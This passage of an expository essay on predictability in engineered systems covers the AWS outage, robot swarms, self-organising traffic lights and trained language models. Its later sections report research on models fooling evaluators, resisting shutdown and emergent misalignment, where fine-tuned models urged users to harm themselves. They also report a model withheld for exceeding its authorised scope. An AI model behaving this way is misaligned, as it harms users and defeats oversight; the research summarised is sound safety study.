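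Leveson and colleagues instead explain accidents as the result of missing or ineffective constraints on how parts interact. By their account, the Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although none of its components had failed. Its legs produced a normal burst of sensor noise when they unfolded, and the software, working as specified, treated the noise as a sign of landing and shut down the engines, an interaction the designers had not accounted for. Leveson and colleagues add that accidents often happen when a controller's model of the process no longer matches reality, and that processes managed by several controllers are especially vulnerable. Both points apply to Enactor A, which relied on an outdated check while Enactor B changed the same records.

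This explanation fits the race better than Perrow's because the missing constraint can be stated in one sentence. But it is easy to state after the failure, and Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's argument that engineers cannot anticipate every interaction in a complex system. Their argument for constraints is strongest where a single rule excludes many sequences of events. A rule that no older plan may replace a newer one would cover every possible delay, so engineers would not have to foresee the particular delays of 19 October. Farahbakhsh and colleagues provide some evidence that this approach can work more generally. They redesigned the gaming company's server manager and proved that it would recover from a defined class of disturbances, and they say the proof did not require knowing the original fault.

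### The constraints Amazon added

Loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and Leveson and colleagues give this as an important reason engineers do not use them everywhere. AWS listed the changes it had made or planned but did not discuss their drawbacks. The last column lists the likely drawbacks.

| Change | What it prevents | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until they are fixed | A repeat of the race | Automation: address records no longer adjust by themselves to failures and new capacity |
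| Fixing the race and adding protection against incorrect plans | Old or faulty plans taking effect | Speed: extra checks take time and might block an unusual plan that is correct |
| Limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks | False alarms taking healthy machines out of service | Speed: faulty machines stay in use longer when an alarm is real |
| Limiting new work in EC2's network-settings system according to the length of its queue | A backlog that keeps growing | Capacity: customers wait or get refusals at busy times |
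| Testing how EC2's management software recovers its leases | Later changes that damage recovery | Engineers' time and possibly slower releases |

Only one region had failed, but AWS turned off the automation everywhere as a precaution. Howard said the design was identical in every region, which makes it easier to understand but also means that all regions shared the defect. AWS had described automation as crucial for keeping hundreds of thousands of DynamoDB's address records up to date.

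Some of the planned protections are new mechanisms, so Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to them too. The limit on removing capacity, for example, rests on the assumption that most sudden alarms are false. In a real failure across many machines, the load balancer could keep sending requests to servers that cannot answer, and the callers would then retry.

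## Robot swarms and traffic lights that organise themselves

The three Enactors in Amazon's address system worked independently, and one unlucky sequence of their actions emptied the record. Engineers can also deliberately build a system from independent parts, with rules that lead to a useful result after almost any sequence of actions. Harvard researchers have done this with robots, and traffic researchers have tried it with traffic lights.

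### A thousand robots that form a shape

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal tested a swarm of 1,024 coin-sized robots called Kilobots. According to Robohub's *thousand robot swarm self assembles into arbitrary shapes*, they can form shapes including a star, a wrench and the letter K, and most earlier swarms had fewer than 100 robots. A Kilobot slides across a table on two vibration motors, too erratically to travel far in a straight line. It exchanges infrared messages with robots up to 10 cm away and uses signal strength to estimate their distance, but it cannot sense their direction.

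Every robot has the same program and a picture of the target shape. The robots start packed together, without any information about where they are. A person places four specially programmed seed robots beside the group to mark where the shape should grow. The rest happens through local rules:

1. The seeds send out a number that goes up by one each time a robot passes it on. Each robot's number therefore indicates roughly how far it is from the seeds.
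2. By comparing numbers with its neighbours, a robot can tell whether it is on the outer edge of the group. A random selection of the robots on the edge start moving, which limits crowding.
3. A moving robot follows the edge of the group until it reaches the seeds, steering by its distance from the stationary robots it passes.
4. It calculates its position from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already have theirs. Two distances would leave two possible positions, as with the joint in the four-bar linkage, and a third rules one of them out.
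5. It follows the edge of the growing shape until its position lies inside the picture. It then stops when it is about to leave the shape again, or when it is next to a stationary robot with the same number.

The shape grows in layers. Each of the two runs with the full swarm took about 12 hours, partly because only robots at the edge can move. Both runs, and eleven smaller experiments, finished without human help. In ten of the smaller experiments, about 100 robots formed the same rectangle. The accuracy was similar each time, but the robots packed together differently. The researchers could therefore predict the outline but not each robot's position.

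Rubenstein and his colleagues proved that the method can form any shape without holes, subject to a few other restrictions. Real robots have faults that the proof does not cover, and rare faults become common in a large group. If, for illustration, each robot had a 0.1 per cent chance of getting stuck during a run, the chance of at least one getting stuck would be about 3 per cent with 30 robots and about 63 per cent with 1,000. One stuck robot can block every robot behind it. The researchers therefore had the robots use their neighbours to detect faults. If a robot is running its motors but its distances to its neighbours do not change, it resets the motors or signals the others to go round it.

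The experiments also produced behaviour that idealised models had not predicted. Jams formed behind slow robots. Moving robots sometimes knocked stationary ones out of line, which created sharp corners that later robots hit more often. Some finished shapes were slightly warped. These errors did not stop the assembly, partly because the program specifies the shape's boundary but not each robot's exact place inside it.

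### Robots that build to a plan

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes TERMES, a system of robots that build with square foam bricks and climb over what they have built. The system aims for an exact result because a staircase with a missing step may be useless, whereas a warped star is still recognisable. Each robot can carry one brick, climb or descend one brick's height at a time, and sense only what is close by. It chooses its actions based on the arrangement of bricks it finds. This is an example of stigmergy, the biologists' term for coordination through changes to shared surroundings, which termites use to build their mounds.

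Robots that laid bricks wherever the design called for one would soon create cliffs too high to climb, or gaps too narrow to fill. To prevent this, a program called a compiler turns the user's design into a map before building starts. The map gives the final height of each stack and a one-way direction of travel between neighbouring sites. All robots use the same map and the same rule for laying bricks. If h is the present height of a site in bricks and H is its final height, a robot may add a brick there only when

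- h < H at that site,
- every neighbouring site upstream, from which robots arrive, is already higher or has reached its final height, and
- every neighbouring site downstream has the same present height, unless the final heights of the two sites differ by more than one brick, in which case robots never step between them.

Suppose robots enter over a finished site one brick high, then cross site A, which needs two bricks, and leave over site B, which needs one. The first robot lays a brick at A. The second is not allowed to add another there while B is empty, so it lays its brick at B. The third lays the second brick at A. Without the downstream condition, A could have reached two bricks while B was empty, leaving a two-brick drop that no robot could descend.

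Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following these rules will complete the structure. The main danger is deadlock, in which the rules forbid every remaining brick. If that happened, each unfinished site would have an unfinished neighbour blocking it, either a lower stack downstream or an equally high one upstream. A chain from each site to the neighbour blocking it could never return to an earlier site, because the one-way map has no loops. The number of sites is finite, so the chain would have to end at a site where a robot may add a brick, which contradicts the assumption that every brick is forbidden.

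This guarantee requires the compiler to find a map without loops on which robots can reach every site from the entrance and leave again, in steps of at most one brick. Some designs have no such map. The compiler can detect this, but in the worst case its search time grows exponentially with the number of sites. The robots must also stay far enough apart that no two change neighbouring sites at once, and outside interference must not break the building rules.

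The guarantee also depends on each robot carrying out its actions correctly, just as the seL4 proof depends on correct hardware. The real robots did not always act correctly. In a four-hour test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times. It failed in 3 of 30 attempts to attach a brick. The researchers had to put it back on the ground and reset it six times, after faults that included a dusty sensor and a fall from the structure.

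The guarantee covers the final structure but not the order of work or the finishing time. *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011) estimates the time for an earlier version in which all robots follow a single path. If fetching a brick takes L steps, one robot needs between about N(√N + L) and N(N + L) steps to place N bricks, ignoring constant factors. N robots that never interfere need about N + L. With 100 bricks and L = 50, that is 6,000 to 15,000 steps for one robot and 150 for a hundred. Real teams would be slower because robots have to wait for those ahead.

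A central controller with an overhead camera can coordinate a team of robots more efficiently and recover from problems faster, according to *Self-organizing robots*, a news report on the TERMES work. But the controller becomes harder to run as the team grows, and its failure can stop the whole project.

### Traffic lights without a timetable

Many traffic lights follow timings that engineers calculate from average traffic, and some systems adjust these timings to recent demand. Gershenson (2019), in *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that these adjustments are too slow, because the number of waiting cars changes every cycle. The time needed to calculate the best timings for all junctions together also grows exponentially with the number of junctions, so the traffic changes before the calculation ends.

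Under Gershenson's rule, each junction gives priority to the direction with more demand. A few cars on a quiet street have to wait, so others catch up with them and form a group, or platoon. Platoons help to coordinate the lights, because a large enough one can trigger a green light before it arrives, and the gaps between platoons let cross traffic through. In dense traffic, priority goes to the street with more free space beyond the junction, which keeps cars from blocking the crossing.

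The method in Lämmer and Helbing's *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (2008) relies on short-term forecasts, like the controller that balances the Pendubot. Sensors measure the approaching traffic, and each light calculates how many vehicles will arrive soon and how long it would have to stay green for them, as Berg (2010) explains in *'Self-Regulating' Traffic Lights Reduce Waiting Time*. Lämmer and Helbing consider longer forecasts impossible because the traffic affects the lights ahead, which then affect the traffic.

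*Self-Organized Control of Irregular or Perturbed Network Traffic* describes a forerunner of this method that keeps lights red by default so that they can respond quickly. In sparse traffic, a single car gets a green light on arrival, whereas Gershenson's rule may keep it waiting until others join it. Roads are not served in a fixed order, so one may get two green phases before another gets any. In his thesis, Lämmer (2007) expects a green wave, a run of green lights along a route, to form by itself exactly when it reduces waiting at the individual junctions.

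Most of the detailed evidence comes from simulations. Gershenson reports efficient or optimal coordination in simulations of up to ten thousand junctions, but adds that the lack of standard benchmarks makes comparison difficult. TU Dresden (2009) describes how Lämmer tested his method in a simulation of a district where the city and several engineering firms had already tuned the lights. The method cut public transport's waiting time at lights by more than half, and cars crossed the area 9 per cent faster than with a conventional green wave. But he also added detectors further up the road. A central controller with the same extra information might have improved too, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from local control.

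Evidence from real streets is more limited. *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt* (Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear improvement in traffic quality from a trial of Lämmer's method in Lucerne, Switzerland. Lämmer co-wrote the article, but ETH Zurich researchers also studied the effects, in *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung* (Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas, 2020). The Dresden percentages come from a computer model and are not estimates for Lucerne. Earlier German field tests, in Hamburg and Bremerhaven, compared fixed timings, conventional local rules and network-wide control based on a traffic model. None was clearly best for delays or the number of stops. The network-wide method had slight advantages over the local rules, but not consistently throughout the day.

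### When a whole is more predictable than its parts

A group can be predictable even when each member is not, because individual deviations tend to cancel out. As a worked example, take 1,000 robots that each complete a task with probability 0.95. The expected number of successes is 950. If N is the number of robots, p the probability of success and ρ the correlation between any two robots, the standard deviation of that number is

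√(N·p(1 − p)·(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

If the robots succeed or fail independently, ρ = 0 and the standard deviation is about 7, so the total will almost always be between 930 and 970. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 69, ten times as large, even though each robot is as reliable as before.

A common cause can produce such a correlation. Suppose that on nine days out of ten each robot succeeds with probability 0.973, but on the tenth the floor is damp and the probability drops to 0.743. The average is still 0.95 and the correlation is still about 0.1. Out of 1,000 robots, about 973 succeed on most days and about 743 on damp days, but the total is almost never 950.

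Adding robots does not solve this. If the robots are independent, the standard deviation of the proportion that succeed shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below about 7 percentage points, and the proportion is no easier to predict for 1,000 robots than for 10 independent ones. Identical robots are cheap to make and easy to replace, but a fault in their shared program can affect all of them at once. Interactions can also create correlations, as when a slow Kilobot delays the robots behind it.

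Engineers can use averaging deliberately. Beal's *Engineered Self-Organization Approaches to Adaptive Design* describes a simulation in which 10,000 electrical devices match their total demand to a changing target. Each device compares a summary of the group's state with the target and decides at random whether to switch. For example, if 10,000 running devices each switch off with probability 0.2, about 2,000 will do so, with a standard deviation of only 40, without anyone having to choose which ones. Repeated measurement then corrects the remaining error.

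Beal points out that averaging fails for tasks such as choosing a single leader. If each of 10,000 devices volunteers with probability 1 in 10,000, the expected number of volunteers is one, but the chance of getting exactly one is only about 37 per cent. The devices need another rule for when none or several volunteer.

The result of TERMES is predictable because every permitted order of building leads to the same structure. The system does not rely on averaging, since one wrongly placed brick could stop the work, however many others were in the right place.

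### What designers fix and how they find the rules

In all of these systems, the designers fixed a good deal in advance.

| System | Fixed by the designers | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Kilobots | Program, target picture, seed positions, 10 cm communication range | Which robot goes where, and how the robots pack together |
| TERMES | Final heights, directions of travel, conditions for adding a brick | Which robot lays which brick, and much of the order |
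| Self-organising signals | Rule for turning green, sensors and their range | When each light changes, and where platoons or green waves form |

Researchers call this approach guided self-organisation. The designer steers a system towards a wanted result, but the order still comes from interactions between its parts. Gershenson describes a case in the Mexico City Metro, where passengers used to push onto trains before others could get off. In December 2016 his group put up signs at one station showing where the doors would open, with a request to leave space for those getting off. Passengers then began to queue, sometimes up the stairs, though they had not been asked to and the researchers had not expected it. The signs were a constraint that helped order to form, as lanes do on a motorway.

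Gershenson thinks engineers should give up the desire for complete control, partly because formal proofs assume idealised situations. The TERMES proof does assume them, but it still rules out a whole class of failures in robots that have no central controller.

Finding suitable local rules is difficult because small changes in a rule can have large effects on the whole. Fromm found no general formal method for deriving rules from a desired pattern, and recommends that engineers form hypotheses and test them by experiment. Even a row of on-or-off cells, where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, has 256 possible rules. Fromm estimates that only 2 to 5 per cent of them produce really complex behaviour. A researcher can try all 256, but a grid like the Game of Life's, where each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours, has 2⁵¹² possible rules,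 or about 10¹⁵⁴.

Beal proposes starting from a few mechanisms that already work and combining them only in ways that keep their behaviour predictable. In Proto, a programming language he describes, a programmer specifies what a whole region of devices should do, and a compiler produces the instructions for each device. The TERMES compiler does something similar for structures built from bricks. Both save the designer from searching through every possible rule, but they work only for certain kinds of task. Beal acknowledges that this approach often makes the initial design harder.

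Nagpal, quoted in *Self-organizing robots*, suggested that the best solution might be "something in between the centralized and the decentralized system". *A Centralized Planning and Distributed Execution Method for Shape Filling with Homogeneous Mobile Robots* (2025) combines the two approaches to make shapes with holes, which the Kilobots' method cannot form. A central planner divides the shape into ribbons on a hexagonal grid, and the robots then carry out the plan themselves. The method has a proof of correctness but has so far been tested only in simulation.

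## A trained neural network

The developers of a language model set up a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. How the model answers a question is a result of that procedure, unlike the rule for when a TERMES robot may lay a brick, which the designers wrote themselves.

### What developers design and what training produces

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers choose the architecture, the fixed sequence of calculations that turns the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers. A transformer's layers alternate between attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and groups of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear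 function to the sum.

The developers also choose the training text and the objective. For a text of N tokens, the usual objective is to minimise the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The weights start as random numbers. A program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight w, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

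w ← w − η·∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. After a very large number of these steps, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it behaves as an assistant.

None of this specifies what any particular neuron should do. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) explains how a small transformer trained on Python code chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Like Thompson's evolved circuit, this mechanism was selected by a score rather than designed by a person.

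Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, calls the predictive ability of a trained network weakly emergent. No single neuron has the ability, but the neurons' calculations fully account for it, just as an arrangement of bricks accounts for the shelter a building gives. On this view, people call a network a black box because they understand little about what its numbers mean, not because it does anything other than arithmetic.

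Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. A running network therefore has no free variables in Buchli and Costa Santini's sense, and anyone with a copy of the weights can compute its answer to any prompt. Predicting its behaviour is still difficult, much as it is in the Game of Life, because nobody has a reliable general method for finding out what a network will do in a new situation without running it.

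### Steinhardt's argument

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that deep networks are complex adaptive systems, and that the usual engineering methods are not enough to make them safe. He defined a complex adaptive system as one with many interacting components that adapt to their environment and to each other. In a network, these components are the weights and layers. His other examples include ecosystems, financial markets and road traffic. A new highway built to relieve congestion, for instance, may attract enough drivers to make the congestion worse.

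He considered three standard engineering methods and found each inadequate. Reliability comes from testing under many conditions, but a government that tests its messages on many audiences may still provoke a counterculture that did not exist during the tests. Modularity is hard to maintain because the parts adapt to one another, as when branches of the US government found ways to exert power beyond their original roles. Redundancy, which is common in neural networks because they often learn several copies of a single function, makes a complex system harder to analyse, and an intervention on one part may achieve little if other parts do the same job.

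Steinhardt also warned that such systems can develop goals that nobody gave them. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest even though each ant follows simple rules. Many organisations act to preserve themselves and grow, whatever their official purpose.

Several of his remedies concern training. He recommended making bad behaviour sharply unrewarding from the start, because gradually increasing the pressure gives a model time to adapt, just as low doses of an antibiotic let resistant bacteria survive. A model that begins with error-prone human evaluators could learn to fool them, then get better at it as they improve. He therefore advised developers to start with good oversight and build in safe behaviour throughout training, including accepting shutdown. He also advised training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

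He also suggested not building some systems, avoiding loops in which a system rapidly improves itself, and using a variety of models so that one might stop another. He conceded that this variety could also create harmful competition.

One of several objections from critics was that the argument is partly circular, since people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and such a system will be hard to control. Steinhardt's definition partly avoids this because it refers to interaction and adaptation, not difficulty. But interaction alone does not make a system unpredictable, as the salt crystal shows, so he still needed evidence about networks in particular.

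The same critic pointed out that most of Steinhardt's examples involve a single intervention. A city whose new highway fills up can try something else, such as a toll. The double pendulum supports this objection, because a controller can hold it upright by adjusting repeatedly. But the controller can measure the pendulum's angles at every moment, whereas a network's bad behaviour may appear only in response to rare prompts. Another reader doubted that good oversight would remain possible once a model became much more capable than its overseers.

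Steinhardt also argued against modularity by citing failures of the separation of powers, but he did not consider how many more failures there would have been without it. His examples show that modularity is imperfect, not that it is useless, and the same objection applies to networks.

Steinhardt considered the objection that neurons, unlike drivers or bacteria, are not adaptive agents. He replied that groups of neurons might act as agents within a network, and compared them to compulsions in the human brain. He added that a model is part of a larger system that includes its users, some of whom deliberately look for prompts that get around its safeguards. This second reply is much better supported than the first, which was speculative. Steinhardt acknowledged in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks.

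### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast the average loss of a large model quite well from smaller ones. The loss tends to follow a smooth curve, such as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computing used for training and L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing would remove. As a worked example, let L∞ = 1.5, A = 1 and α = 0.05, with the smallest training run as the unit of computing. Runs of size 1, 10 and 100 have losses of 2.50, 2.39 and 2.29. A developer who fits the curve to these three runs would forecast a loss of 2.21 for a run of size 1,000.

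This works because the loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, like the success rate of 1,000 independent robots. For the same reason, it contains almost no information about rare behaviour. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to an unusual situation, and a fault in the model raises the loss on those tokens from 2 to 10. The average loss would rise by only 0.00008, which a developer would not notice on the loss curve.

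Scores that combine many tests have also risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI, a research organisation, merges benchmark results into its Capabilities Index, and its September 2026 data insight reports that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. But the rate of growth can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

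Researchers disagreed in 2022 and 2023 about how to interpret scores on single tasks. Some reported "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Kim mentions the reply that these jumps came from the choice of benchmark and were not a property of the models. For example, if a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and each token is independently right with probability p, the answer is correct with probability p¹⁰.

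| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Steady improvement in accuracy on each token looks like a sudden jump in the score for whole answers. The dispute over these jumps is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The jumps still matter in practice because users need the whole answer to be right, and developers can track gradual improvement only on tasks that somebody has thought to test. Steinhardt notes that researchers discovered some important behaviours, including sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), only when they ran large automated tests.

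### Emergent misalignment

Developers expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change how a model does that task and not much else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found an exception when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humans.

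In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the flaws in the code mattered or whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and tested each copy with 44 unrelated prompts.

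Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training gave similar results. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it examples, which suggests that training can easily produce this kind of behaviour.

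Emergent misalignment is hard to summarise as a single rate. Usually, a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a coherent answer with an alignment score below 30 counts as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues point out that the result depends on the questions, the grader and the thresholds, and that many researchers have used fewer than ten questions. They built a test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and applied it to eight models and thirteen training sets. They left out items from the same field as the training data because a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, is expected to give more of it.

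For twelve of the thirteen sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the effect came from the content of the answers. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. But the researchers trained each model only once on each set, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

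#### Explanations of the effect

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to features inside the model that correspond to personas. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, and among them found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Increasing the most effective one, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better. They also repaired a model that had learned from insecure code by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples.

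In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of such features in four other models. They searched a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in models that had been well behaved.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They argue that misalignment spreads from the training examples to prompts that the original model represents in a similar way. If x is the list of numbers that a prompt produces in a middle layer of the model, and μ is the average of those lists over the training examples, the distance between them is

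d = 1 − (x·μ)/(|x||μ|).

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Across twelve combinations of model and training set, the average correlation between a prompt's distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Models that the researchers had only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern, which would be surprising if fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil persona.

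They also challenged the idea that misalignment has one common direction inside a model. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing the misalignment direction they had found in that model reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

These results weaken the claim that a single mechanism explains every case. They do not refute the persona experiments, because strengthening a feature can cause misalignment even if fine-tuning also causes it in other ways. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled because supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and tests.

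The distance measure is an advance in prediction, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal numbers before fine-tuning could help to predict its behaviour afterwards. But the figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the measure predicts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts, and reported the layer with the best result. The measure also ranks prompts by risk but does not predict how harmful the answers will be overall, and a developer who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have had no reason to calculate it.

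#### A model that OpenAI did not release

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October because, in internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. This fault may have a different cause from emergent misalignment, but researchers discovered both by testing models after training. OpenAI's tests stopped the release, but passing them would not have provided the kind of assurance that the seL4 proof gives.

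### Getting the same answer twice

Even a fixed model often gives different answers to the same prompt. This is partly by design, because the program that runs the model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. But answers often vary even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token and the answer should stay the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why.

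Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the machine adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long lists of numbers, and a tiny difference in the result can change which of two almost equally probable tokens it picks, so that it generates every later token from a different text.

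Thinking Machines Lab found that the cause was not the order in which the chip's parallel processors finish. Many engineers had blamed that order because it might change each time, as it does with the threads that Lee criticised. But when the lab's engineers repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical.

The variation arises because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes to keep all the processors busy. The number of other users therefore affects the order of addition, although no information passes between them. Someone who controls the whole server can repeat the calculation, but someone who sees only one request can't predict the result. This is another example of Ashby's point that predictability depends on the observer.

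To fix this, the engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size. The usual software might divide a list of 1,000 items into four groups of 250, or into a different number of groups when the server is more or less busy. The new version always uses groups of 256, which leaves a final group of 232.

They tested the fix by asking a model with 235 billion weights the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. With the usual software, they got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City". With the fix, all 1,000 answers were the same.

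The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improvement to the attention calculation cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than with the usual software. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the delay to unoptimised code, so the unavoidable slowdown may be smaller. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since built on this work.

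The guarantee does not extend to different equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of graphics processors also change a model's answers. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Repeatable output helps engineers reproduce a fault and check whether they have fixed it. It also helps with reinforcement learning, where the program that generates answers and the program that adjusts the weights often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through, but it ran smoothly when the two programs agreed exactly.

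However, being able to repeat an answer does not help predict the answer to a slightly different prompt. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions and gave them to models with emergent misalignment. The additions hardly changed the questions' meaning, yet the average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, varied by about 50 to 75 points depending on the tokens added. Each average covered 30 answers to one version of a question, so chance differences between single answers cannot explain most of this variation. The distance measure that had worked well for different questions did not reliably predict these changes.

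### A network with most of its connections removed

Fixing the order of addition constrains how the computer runs a network but doesn't make the network easier to understand. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the network itself by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In an ordinary transformer, which they call dense, almost all weights are nonzero, so each neuron can affect many others.

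After each training step, their program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The researchers choose how many weights to keep, and training determines which ones.

To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers chose 20 simple Python tasks, each requiring the model to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it while everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same loss. The circuit for closing quotation marks had only nine connections. Disabling a circuit while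 leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

The researchers used one circuit to predict a specific mistake. The circuit chooses between one and two closing brackets at the end of a row in a Python list, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so the circuit can tell them apart. But two open brackets among 20 tokens also give 0.1, and the circuit responds as if there were only one. The researchers expected long lists to cause this error, and they did, both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This forecast is much more specific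 than a loss curve can give, because the researchers could tell which inputs would fail and why.

Buchli and Costa Santini left testing their trade-off to later work, and this experiment resembles such a test. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but increased the loss, so the model became easier to understand but less capable. When Gao and colleagues made the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, both circuit size and loss fell. A larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, so training can find a better arrangement. The trade-off therefore holds at a fixed size, but engineers can ease it by using a larger network.

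A sparse model needs between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this are about 16 times as fast as the units that can handle scattered numbers. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits clear.

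The results partly provide the test of modularity that Steinhardt's essay lacked. One of his readers had suggested that if researchers could find modules inside a network, they could test each one separately and control their interactions, as Leveson recommends for other systems. The small circuits show that training can produce fairly separate mechanisms if developers limit the connections. But the evidence comes from simple tasks, and the researchers studied only three circuits in detail, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's work. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and many parts still do more than one job.

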